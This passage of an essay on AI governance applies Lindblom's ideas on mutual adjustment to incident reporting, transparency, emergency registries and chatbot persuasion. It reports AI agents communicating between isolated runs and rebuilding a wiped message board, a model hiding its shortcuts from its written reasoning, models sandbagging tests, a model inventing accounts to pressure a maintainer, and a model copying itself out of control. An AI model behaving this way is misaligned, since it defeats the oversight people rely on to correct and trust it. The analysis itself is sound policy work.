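Common definitions and forms can partly solve this problem, because jurisdictions can share them while still disagreeing about how strict to be. All three states have moved in this direction by letting federal rules substitute for some of their own. California and New York do this for incident reporting. Illinois's "Interoperability" provision goes further and lets a developer satisfy the whole act by meeting a suitable federal standard, but only if that standard includes audits at least as strict as Illinois's. None of the three accepts a report filed in another state. A single incident form accepted by all three agencies would remove much of the duplication and give later lawmakers comparable data, while letting New York keep its shorter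 deadline and Illinois its audits.

States that share a definition can also share its mistakes. If developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, none of the three laws will cover those models. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. But New York and Illinois wrote the 10²⁶ threshold into their own statutes, so they would have to amend them to match any change California makes.

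## What the parties must know: transparency and information sharing

California's Department of Technology can improve the state's definition of a frontier model only if it knows what developers can now build with less computing power, and the developers hold most of that knowledge. Lindblom might have thought this a smaller problem than it looks. He argued in 1961 that mutual adjustment makes no "staggering demands for information", because nobody has to collect the facts a central coordinator would need. He also expected the process to produce some information, since leaders who compete for followers have to work out what those followers want.

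A player who adjusts parametrically can do without an overview of all possible outcomes only if it has accurate information about the other players' moves. In Scharpf and Mohr's simulation, with eight players and three options each, finding the best outcome required more than 52,000 payoffs. A player who adjusts parametrically compares only three, its own payoffs from each of its options given what the other seven are doing. But the other seven can combine their choices in 3⁷, or 2,187, ways, and the player has to know which combination it faces. If one other player's choice is hidden, three combinations fit what the player can see, and its best option may be different in each.

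### Noticing effects and checking promises

Adapting to a harm requires less knowledge than influencing the party that caused it. The churches in Lindblom's highway story can respond to falling attendance without knowing its cause. A company that an AI agent has attacked may be able to repair its systems without knowing who was responsible, but it can't ask the developer to stop the agent or to warn the next victim unless it finds out whose agent it was.

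Bargainers also have to check promises. Suppose a developer promises to train its next model slowly. Breaking the promise in secret would gain it G, and exposure, which has probability q, would cost it L. Self-interest will keep the developer to its word only if

qL > G.

If a company gains 10 by cheating and loses 40 if exposed, the chance of exposure must be above 25% to deter cheating. Outside auditors are one way to raise that chance. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the six companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. These pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor who exposes a breach a year later may do little to deter a company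 that expects to win the race by then.

### Models that stay inside the company

A rival or an agency can learn a good deal about a released model by using it. But employees of Anthropic and OpenAI say their companies have more powerful models that they haven't released, and outsiders can't learn about those in the same way. Such a model may already be helping to build its successor, so the developer may have made an important move that nobody outside the company can see.

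Sometimes the developer doesn't know about an incident either. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the months before OpenAI discovered that its agents had escaped, drawing on a brief by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly established. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic in May, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The agents had been communicating between runs that were supposed to stay separate. When OpenAI wiped their message board, the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting. A legal duty to disclose incidents would have achieved little between May and July, because OpenAI did not yet know it had a serious incident to disclose.

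Outsiders can respond when developers disclose how they use AI internally. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that evidence of AI greatly speeding up Anthropic's development work, followed by less alarming evidence from OpenAI, increased fears that AI would soon train its successors without human help. California published proposals for independent laboratory monitors and emergency shutdowns at about the same time, though the disclosures may not have prompted them. Still, legislators can hardly write sensible rules for the internal use of AI if they have no idea how companies use it.

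### Four kinds of information

The value and the cost of a disclosure depend heavily on its subject.

| Information | Who holds it | Who needs it | What disclosure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities:** what a model can do | The developer, and any evaluators it admits | Agencies that must prepare defences, and rivals trying to pace themselves | It shows rivals what is possible and thieves what is worth stealing |
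| **Safeguards:** how the developer controls the model | The developer's safety and security staff | Evaluators, customers and other developers | Little for general methods, but exact details can help attackers |
| **Incidents:** what has gone wrong | The developer, and sometimes a victim or evaluator | Victims, authorities and developers with the same weakness | Embarrassment, lawsuits and clues for attackers |
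| **Intentions:** what a party will do next, and under what conditions | Senior executives and officials | Anyone bargaining over the pace of development | Loss of room to manoeuvre, and possible trouble with competition law |

Deciding what to share is hardest for information about capabilities. If a developer warns that its next model can find flaws in common software, defenders can repair them before the release. But rivals also learn that such a model is possible and may hurry to build one. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the AI race, knowing how far others have got can make everyone less safe. A developer can reduce this risk by telling defenders what its model does without revealing how it trained the model.

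Information about incidents gives rivals less of an advantage, but a developer still has little reason to publicise its own. Suppose a company that issues a warning loses 5 units through embarrassment, while each of five other companies gains 3. The group gains 10 overall, but the company that issued the warning is worse off. If all six companies share one incident each, every company loses 5 and gains 15 from the others' warnings. An agreement to share can therefore benefit everyone, but a member that hides its own incident still gains the 15 without losing the 5.

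There are also legitimate reasons for secrecy. A full explanation of a safeguard may reveal how a developer trains its models, which is a trade secret. To fix a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards), developers need its exact wording, but anyone who receives the wording could leak it. Mengesha suggests giving sensitive details only to selected recipients, or releasing them after a delay. A delay works well for a flaw that developers can repair in the meantime, but badly for news that a rival has started a large training run, because that news is useful only during the run.

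Competition law is a bigger obstacle to sharing intentions than to sharing the other kinds of information. Two companies that tell each other when they will release their next models could be limiting what they sell, which is not true of companies that warn each other about a jailbreak. Companies may also prefer to keep their intentions vague because, as Mengesha points out, ambiguity preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors.

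Rosenbacke and colleagues look for disclosures that one company could make alone without falling behind its competitors. They want each laboratory to name the people who can stop a training run or a release, and to publish how long it takes to build a system and to check it. Naming the people reveals nothing about a model's abilities. Publishing the building time is riskier than they suggest, because rivals could see how fast the company is moving.

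### Frameworks, system cards and scores

Published safety frameworks mainly set out what a developer intends to do if a model becomes dangerous enough. A system card describes a particular model's capabilities and safeguards. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has sections on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and testing by outside organisations. It also covers whether the model recognises tests or deliberately does badly on them.

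With both documents, a reader can compare what a company promised with what it found. However, a system card is normally published when the model is released, which is too late for anyone worried about internal use. The developer also chooses most of the tests. Some companies have published late or not at all. Stanford University (2025) reported that Meta issued no technical report for its flagship model Llama 4. Google was so late with its documents for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers asked about its public commitments.

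*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the best-known attempt to grade developers' openness, gave 13 companies scores out of 100. IBM received 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney received 14 each. The average fell from 58 the year before to about 40, although part of the fall may come from new questions and newly added companies. The companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used for training, how people use their models and how the models affect society.

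Publishing transparency scores can push companies to disclose more, but only up to a point. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. Customers may have more influence. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned, on average, about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing how they build their models. Unlike a person using a free chatbot, a business can insist on these disclosures before it signs a contract.

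A high score doesn't show that a company is safe, or that it has published what its rivals and regulators most need. IBM is not competing to train the most capable models, so it gives up less by being open. A developer could also disclose all its training data without telling outsiders what its unreleased agents are doing.

### Google's training mistake

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which Google published on 13 October 2026, gives much more specific information about a training run that went wrong. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this reasoning to look for misconduct. Google had set a penalty to discourage a model from taking shortcuts, but accidentally applied it to the written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning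 them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Other developers can learn a lot from this mistake because it is hard to detect. A company that made it would find fewer suspicious passages in its model's reasoning and might conclude that the training had worked. After reading Google's account, the company can check whether its own penalties affect what its models write. Google loses almost nothing by sharing the lesson, since it does little to help others build a more capable model.

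However, this disclosure was unusually easy to make. Google presented the mistake as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, so disclosing it supported an existing policy. A developer has less reason to publish a fault it can't yet fix, even though its rivals may need that warning more urgently.

### Private warnings and official reports

Developers can exchange more sensitive material in private. The Frontier Model Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that the Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum worked with its members' experts and lawyers for about a year to set the scope of a voluntary agreement, which the members signed in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what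 they share: flaws in models, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

This list leaves out training schedules, release dates and plans to slow down. The omission probably makes it easier to comply with competition law, but the agreement therefore does not provide the information the parties would need to bargain over pace.

It is hard to tell how well the agreement works. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, called the details of the agreement's use unclear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and had used the agreement to develop ways of handling biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful work. The Forum gave no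 figures, and no example of a flaw that one member fixed because another had warned it. Some secrecy is unavoidable, but outsiders can't tell whether members share their own embarrassing failures or only attacks by other people. The Forum planned to try sharing with frontier developers that are not members, which matters because xAI and the Chinese developers are outside it.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, and warns that a mechanism that confuses them may be too broad to act on. Its slides for a workshop at the US standards agency NIST describe reporting as something a company does after an incident, within a fixed time, and usually in one direction, from industry to an authority. Response means containing the harm while the incident is happening, so it has to include the people affected. A company whose servers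 are under attack needs a telephone call that day, because a report to a state agency two weeks later will not help it.

The new state laws mainly provide for reporting. California has not yet had to publish a summary of incidents, so outsiders cannot judge how many incidents companies have reported, or how promptly. Confidential reports may also fail to warn other companies. Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI publicly disclosed the July 2026 incident. If OpenAI had told only a state agency, Anthropic might not have known it had reason to search unless officials passed the warning on.

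### Government institutes and the Paris Declaration

Several governments have institutes that test advanced models, such as Britain's AISI. These institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. If British testers evaluate one model and Japanese testers evaluate another with different methods, nobody can tell whether a difference in results comes from the models or the methods. Common methods would solve this problem, but they would also give the institutes the same blind spots.

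Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine heads of state or government and nine companies signed on 9 November, recognises the network's role in making results comparable. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. The signatories only recognised the value of sharing "material precursor signals of serious harm", of better reporting, and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. Such signals could include the strange traffic OpenAI's engineers noticed in May.

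*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but it is further weakened by the absence of Google, Meta, xAI and the governments of the United States and China. It therefore does little to help the two most important national rivals see what each other is doing.

### Rivals as testers

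In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes.

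A rival is a useful tester because it has the skill to find faults and a motive to report them. It also has a motive to choose tests on which its own models do well, so the results are more informative when both companies test each other. The exercise covered only publicly available models. Giving a competitor access to an unreleased model would be much riskier for a developer, although outsiders know least about those models. Even access to public models caused friction that summer, when Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude over a breach of its terms, while saying that it would still allow safety testing.

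### A registry of plans for emergencies

Most of these arrangements concern what models can do or what has already gone wrong. Mengesha worries more that developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments don't know how the others would respond in an emergency. In one of Mengesha's scenarios, a model copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, which leaves everyone unsure how dangerous it is. Without preparation, the parties would first discuss such a case during the crisis.

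Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which would work as follows:

1. An independent panel with rotating members chooses a set of possible emergencies.
2. Each party files a plan for each one, stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it has set aside.
3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps and overlaps.
4. Drills and real incidents show which scenarios and plans need to change.

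Parties that file good plans might receive lighter regulation, public computing power or government contracts. They might also post a bond that they would lose if they didn't act as promised. The authority would not give orders during a crisis, so the parties would still adjust to one another, but with a better idea of what to expect. Mengesha borrows parts of the design from older systems, such as the international rules that require countries to report disease outbreaks promptly and the common scale for classifying nuclear accidents.

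Companies and governments will not all join. Mengesha replies that even partial coordination has value, because it reduces uncertainty among those who are willing, and that a registry could begin within one country or between two. A small example shows when this is true. Suppose a model has copied itself onto rented computers. Its developer can trace the copies and a cloud company can shut down the machines, but neither step works without the other. Acting costs each of them 3, and success is worth 10 to each. The developer will act only if it thinks the chance p that the cloud company will do its part satisfies

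10p > 3,

which means a chance above 30%. If each company puts the other's chance of acting at 20%, neither acts, although both would gain 7 by acting together. If they file believable plans and each raises its estimate to 90%, both act. They benefit even if nobody else has joined the registry.

Now suppose that some of the copies are on the machines of a second cloud company, which has filed no plan. If the developer still gives it a 20% chance of acting, the chance that both cloud companies act is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%, and the developer does nothing. Partial coordination achieves little when success depends on someone who has stayed out. It can even do harm if a company is unlikely to carry out its plan. If the first cloud company files an impressive plan but has only a 20% chance of carrying it out, a developer that relies on the plan spends 3 for an expected benefit of 2. Mengesha recognises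 the danger of false confidence, and drills would help expose such plans.

The registry would do less to slow a race. In the testing game, a developer does better by hurrying no matter what its rival plans, so learning the plan would not change its choice. Mengesha supports the claim about partial coordination by citing research on coordination games, in which players gain by matching each other's choices. Mengesha also cites an experiment on climate change in which cooperation collapsed when players did not know how much damage would trigger a catastrophe. Mengesha attributes the collapse to uncertainty about how others would respond. But to learn where the danger begins, the parties would need more than a registry of responses. They would need the information about capabilities that developers are most reluctant to share.

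Mengesha also argues that an imperfect system now is better than a perfect one later. This is convincing for drills, which the parties can easily revise after each attempt, but less so for lighter regulation, which a company could receive as a reward for a well-written plan long before an emergency showed whether the plan worked.

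## Impaired inquiry: when citizens and officials cannot examine their problems clearly

Disclosure improves decisions only if the people who receive the information can make sense of it. In the 1960s Lindblom largely took this for granted. He expected somebody to notice each neglected harm and a new pressure group to form whenever one interest grew too strong. By 1990 he had given up much of this optimism and was writing about impaired inquiry, his term for people's socially caused inability to examine their problems and wants clearly. If everyone has learned to regard a harm as normal, no watchdog will object to it, and partisans who adjust to one another will leave it unaddressed.

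### Business power and circularity

The change began with *Politics and Markets* (1977). As The New York Review of Books explained in 1978, Lindblom found that business has three kinds of power that other interest groups lack. Executives decide where to build, whom to employ and which technologies to develop, and consumers control these decisions only loosely. Governments need jobs and growth but cannot order companies to invest, so they must offer inducements such as subsidies and tax relief. Companies also spend far more on politics than unions do. In *Politics is no Match for Business*, Blokland sees this privileged position in Elon Musk's dealings with the government of Brandenburg, where Tesla opened a factory.

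Businesses spend some of the money on messages that praise free enterprise in general. Lindblom thought such messages produce circularity, in which people come to want what those in power already offer. Voters still control the government through elections, but business has helped shape what they vote for. Mobil Oil bought a newspaper advertisement attacking Lindblom's argument.

An invented example shows why circularity is hard to detect. On a scale of strictness from 0 to 100, voters want AI rules at 80 and the government offers 20. Each year voters move 30% of the way towards the government's position, and the government moves 10% of the way towards theirs. If v and g are the starting positions of the voters and the government, and a and b are the shares of the gap that each closes per year, they end up together at

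(bv + ag)/(a + b),

which here is 35. Anyone who measured opinion at that point would find a government doing exactly what its voters wanted. But the voters moved 45 points to get there, and the government moved only 15.

Lindblom worried most about what he called "grand issues", such as private enterprise itself and the distribution of wealth. *Lindblom's lament* (Atkinson, 2011) quotes his view that corporate messages on these issues usually confirm what people already think, because the messages praise the status quo.

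In *Inquiry and Change* (1990), Lindblom extended the argument well beyond business. The obstacles he described include ignorance, peer pressure, illiteracy and propaganda in the media, according to a short Publishers Weekly review. He also blamed habits of deference and conformity. In a 2000 interview reproduced by Social Science Works, he complained that American schools tell children to vote but also teach them that politics is "a dirty business".

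He insisted that elites are impaired too. Without conspiring, they spread messages about the value of hierarchy and the danger of equality, and eventually come to believe them. *Assessing incrementalism* stresses instead that elites benefit when ordinary citizens think less clearly. The two accounts are compatible, since people often sincerely believe what suits them. But if elites are also impaired, handing them a difficult problem does not solve it. An AI executive who says that nobody can stop the race may be repeating what investors, rivals and colleagues have told one another for years.

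### Who can say that others are impaired?

The invented voters also illustrate the main difficulty with Lindblom's theory, which is telling impairment from education. If they had moved from 80 to 35 because they learned that strict rules would cost more than they had thought, most people would call the change education. To call it impairment, Lindblom needs to know what the voters would have thought without interference, and nobody grows up without parents, schools and news. He also denied that anyone has the correct answer to questions of value. If scholars are impaired too, their diagnosis of other people is also open to doubt.

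The idea of impaired inquiry also makes it easy to dismiss disagreement. A supporter of data centres can say that the people who voted against them fell for scare stories, and an opponent can say that supporters fell for industry advertising. Neither has to answer the other's arguments, and each can treat a denial as more evidence that the other side was misled.

Lindblom's best defence is to judge how people reached their opinions, not the opinions themselves. An opinion deserves less trust if its holders have never heard a serious argument against it, especially when someone benefits from hiding that argument. According to the publisher's description on Schweitzer Online, he even took disagreement over ends and values as the measure of a society's competence. That goes too far, because people can also agree after thinking carefully. Almost nobody now defends slavery, and that agreement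 isn't evidence of impaired inquiry.

The record on AI also counts against a strong version of circularity. Developers disagreed about SB 1047, and voters rejected data centres in nearly every local ballot despite the industry's money. Lindblom could reply that these are ordinary issues, and that the grand issue is whether private companies should build such powerful systems at all. But some employees of the leading companies now want to stop training new models, so people are questioning that too.

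### Are small steps to blame?

Atkinson thinks Lindblom's later complaints do not vindicate his critics, who had long said that policymaking by small steps protects existing arrangements. Lindblom wrote in 1990 that people were discussing a narrower range of options than even small-step policymaking would lead one to expect. He also described enlightenment as slow and always late in arriving.

Atkinson blames the pull of the status quo, which can prevent even a small change. Part of that pull comes from institutions that give many parties a veto, and the rest is psychological. People generally dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, and they feel less responsible for harm that follows from doing nothing than for harm that follows from acting. Many parents would rather not vaccinate a child even if the disease kills 10 children in 10,000 and the vaccine kills fewer than 5. Having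 to justify a decision can strengthen the preference for the status quo. In one experiment, people who had to justify their choices resisted approving a drug with possibly lethal side effects, even when its benefits outweighed the risks.

These findings explain much of the delay without indoctrination, so a late response is weak evidence of impaired inquiry in Lindblom's sense. They explain less well why some options are never discussed. In AI policy, where development continues by default, the same biases probably favour letting it continue. An official who blocks a harmless model visibly causes a loss, while one who lets a dangerous model through can blame the developer.

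Atkinson thinks small steps can even weaken people's attachment to the status quo, because they accept a cautious trial more readily than a large reform. He makes an exception for cases where results come slowly or the experiment is dangerous.

### Persuasion by chatbots

Persuasion is the most thoroughly studied of the several ways AI could impair inquiry. In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk by text with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and then rate the statement again. Researchers compare them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

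*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 models could persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Opinions shifted by 9.4 points on average. Tailoring the argument to the individual, often the most feared technique, added less than one point. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals.

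People may be harder to persuade during election campaigns. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which chatbots argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 US election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs* reports shifts of about 10 points in Canada and Poland.

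Changing an opinion is different from getting someone to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which chatbots asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who already did.

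Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The AI was more persuasive than elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and also raised more money from participants for Save the Children.

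| Experiment | Participants | Immediate effect | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| British political issues, 2025 | 76,977 | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect left after a month |
| Trump or Harris, 2024 election | 2,306 | 2–3 points | About a third left after a month |
| Real petitions, 2026 | 14,779 | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more people signed | – |
| AI against expert persuaders, 2026 | 6,923, including the charity study | 12.9 points for AI, 7.3 for humans | 1.9 and 0.4 points after 5 to 10 months |

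The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from the number of checkable claims it made, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

Lindblom's defence of partisan analysis depends on an audience that can judge the arguments, but participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of claims were broadly accurate, but the settings that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. For the most persuasive combination of settings, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a shift of 15.9 points, with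 nearly 30% of claims inaccurate. Checking facts would solve only part of the problem, because accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", as David Rand, a senior author of both the 2025 study and the election study, warned in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

Persuasion does not in itself impair inquiry, however. Someone who changes her mind after hearing a dozen true and relevant facts may be thinking more clearly than before. As with human advocates, the danger is greatest when only one side is well equipped to persuade.

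### Flattery

Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, partly because developers train them on human ratings and people like agreement. This behavior, called sycophancy, could worsen people's tendency to look only for confirmation of their ideas, which the psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Many assumed that the rule was to add two, tried triples such as 8, 10, 12, and learned that these fitted. They never tried 1, 2, 3, which would also have fitted, because the rule was only that the numbers increase. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) used this task and found that AI may strengthen the tendency.

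*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became less willing to repair it. The flattering chatbot was less likely than a non-flattering one to mention the other person's perspective, but users trusted it more and were more eager to use it again. The same effect in politics would directly damage mutual adjustment, because partisans have to know what others value before they can defer to them or argue from their values.

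Evidence on political opinions is weaker. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people on gun control, abortion, immigration and healthcare. But according to Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), ordinary models had no effect on political attitudes in those experiments, though models instructed to flatter or disagree sometimes did.

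Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment found evidence against the common fear that chatbots push people's views further apart. They gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, including how to invest, how much to share with a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot flattered them and offered 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it, yet the conversation narrowed the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to grow.

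A chatbot that agrees with someone can still mention a consideration she had missed. On questions with a right answer, people who used the chatbot became more accurate. The chatbot also narrowed the gap between people's views. A more flattering version narrowed it less, but still did not push people further apart than having no chatbot, and users liked it less. Most of the 30 decisions in the study had little to do with political loyalties, so flattery may do more harm in a heated dispute.

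### Narrowing of opinion and expression

Moving closer together is an improvement if people are correcting mistakes, but on questions of taste or value it may mean only that everyone has taken the same advice. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found a similar effect in writing in 2024. Readers rated stories more highly when the writers could get ideas from a language model, but those stories resembled one another more than stories written without that help.

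Writing tools can also influence people's opinions without openly arguing for a view. In an experiment that Maurice Jakesch and colleagues published in 2023, about 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text favouring one side. Their writing favoured that side more, and their views in a later survey had shifted the same way.

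If millions of people draft their letters, articles and legislation with a few models, they may overlook the same arguments, especially because different models often make the same mistakes. That would weaken the competition of ideas without anyone intending it. But these experiments were short and do not show that public debate as a whole has become narrower.

### Fabricated publics

Officials learn what people want partly from letters and public comments. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that broadband companies had funded a campaign responsible for 8.5 million of them. Many were crude copies, but in 2019 a student, Max Weiss, used a language model to write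 1,001 distinct comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the comments, and people in a test could not reliably tell them from human ones. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew them.

Hackenburg and colleagues write that political campaigns and covert influence operations now reportedly use AI to converse with members of the public. Mythos 5 did something similar on a small scale when it invented accounts to pressure a software maintainer. Lindblom wanted policy to respond to how strongly people feel, and a thoughtful letter used to be decent evidence of that because it took an evening to write. When such letters take almost no effort to write, officials have reason to discount the real ones too. There is less evidence that fakes change decisions. The Federal Communications Commission did repeal net neutrality, but its majority had favoured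 repeal from the start.

### Control by parties to the dispute

By February 2026 ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users. OpenAI, which runs it, and the owners of its main rivals have a large stake in AI regulation. Newspaper owners may also have a stake in the news, but readers can compare printed editions, while each chatbot conversation is private and different.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that giving everyone equal access would not remove this power, because the supplier can still decide which positions its model will argue for. A small change to a chatbot can reach all its users at once. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed because the replies were odd, but a slight tilt in answers about AI regulation would be much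 harder to spot.

That case shows what control makes possible, but it is not evidence that developers have tilted their models' answers on AI policy. Their control is also incomplete. In the 2025 experiments, researchers trained a small, freely available model to be at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Small charities and activists could therefore have persuasive models of their own, and so could anyone who wanted to spread falsehoods.

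### AI that helps people think

The persuasive abilities that worry researchers can also correct false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. A chatbot then answered that evidence in a short conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Unlike a leaflet, the chatbot could reply to each person's own reasons. But its accuracy depended on its instructions, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

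AI can also help groups. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator that reads each member's opinion on a political question, drafts a statement the group might endorse, and revises it after members object. In tests with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

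Lindblom valued disagreement, so he would probably have welcomed the first result more than the second. A mediator designed to find agreement could smooth over a conflict that people need to have. Tessler and colleagues partly addressed this worry by checking that the revised statements took account of minority objections. But the groups were only looking for a statement, and no member stood to lose a budget or a business if it passed.

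### From the laboratory to real politics

These experiments show that AI can change opinions and some actions under favourable conditions. Researchers paid participants in most of them, and participants in the election study knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). None of the experiments measured whether chatbots changed the result of an election or the content of a law.

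Reach matters as much as persuasiveness, as *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues. If a chatbot shifts each person it talks to by 12.9 points but reaches only one voter in a hundred, the average voter moves by 0.13 points, and by 0.02 once the effect on each person has faded to 1.9. An advertisement that shifts people by only half a point but reaches half of all voters moves the average by 0.25. The estimated saving from using chatbots is useful but modest. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) put the cost of persuading one voter at $48 to $74 with a chatbot, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning.

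The calculation could change if people talk about politics every week with an assistant they already use. Repeated conversations might renew an effect that would otherwise fade, and the company would not have to pay for an audience. Nobody has yet run an experiment close enough to this situation to show how large the effect would be.

### Lindblom's remedies

Lindblom's proposed remedy was more competition among ideas, not putting better-informed people in charge. He thought the main obstacle was that business and politicians drown out everyone else. In the 2000 interview he proposed to stop companies from funding campaigns, spreading political opinions or paying for research and education. He argued that companies have no vote and that markets would survive without their advertising.

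A complete ban on political statements by AI companies would remove useful information along with the propaganda. It would have covered Anthropic's statement that it could comply with SB 1047, which was among the best evidence of the bill's burden. A ban on advertising also would not affect what a company's chatbot tells its users. Funding competent critics who do not depend on developers, and letting outsiders test how widely used models answer questions about AI policy, might serve Lindblom's aim better.

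He was deeply pessimistic about quick progress, and thought one might have to compare whole centuries to see any improvement. But he doubted that everyone had to become an ideal citizen. In a grocery shop, he said, perhaps 5% of customers watch prices closely, and this "swing group" keeps prices down for everyone else. He thought a similarly small group of active citizens might be enough to improve a democracy, though he admitted this might be far too optimistic.

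A small group of attentive voters can influence an election, because if 5% of voters switch from one candidate to the other, the gap between the two changes by 10 points. The comparison with shopping is weaker, because a shop usually charges everyone the same price, so careful customers keep prices down for careless ones too. A government can instead satisfy attentive voters with a favour that benefits only them. An attentive minority would protect other people from the risks of AI only if it wanted something that would also benefit them, such as safer models, and if enough of its members did not depend on AI developers for their income.

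## When a central authority would do better

Citizens who want safer models need somebody who can require them, and no government can do that for every frontier developer in the world. This is the usual reason for proposing a central authority, but the weaknesses of mutual adjustment don't prove that an authority would do better. The economist Harold Demsetz warned in 1969 against comparing real institutions with ideal ones. Lindblom's opponents made this mistake when they measured Congress against a perfectly informed planner. Lindblom came close to it himself when he compared an overburdened planner with partisans who together notice everything. Mengesha suggests a fairer test of whether a coordination scheme improves on the present situation, even if it can't guarantee success.

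### Lindblom's concession

By 1979 Lindblom had narrowed his claims for mutual adjustment, conceding in "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through" that it hardly operated on the "grand issues", such as private enterprise, because most participants had absorbed the same beliefs about them. He also accepted that policymakers may need to think broadly about possible futures, often speculatively and sometimes in utopian terms, as well as compare small steps.

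This concession about thinking doesn't extend to authority, since people can imagine a distant future without the power to impose it. In the same article, Lindblom blamed much of the slowness of American policy on the number of people who could veto a change. He pointed out that a quick series of small steps can transform a policy sooner than a rare large one. Removing a few vetoes might therefore achieve some of what people want from a central authority.

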